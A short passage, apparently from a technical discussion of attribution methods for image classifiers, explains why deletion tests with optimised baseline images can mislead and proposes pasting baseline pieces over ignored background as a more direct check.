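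A deletion test also pastes only part of the baseline into a photograph at each step. The search makes the activations small only for the whole baseline image, so a piece of it can still produce large activations when pasted beside part of the photograph, such as a dog's ear. Baselines on the decision boundary have the same weakness. A more direct check would paste pieces of the optimised image over background that the classifier ignores and measure whether the output stays the same.
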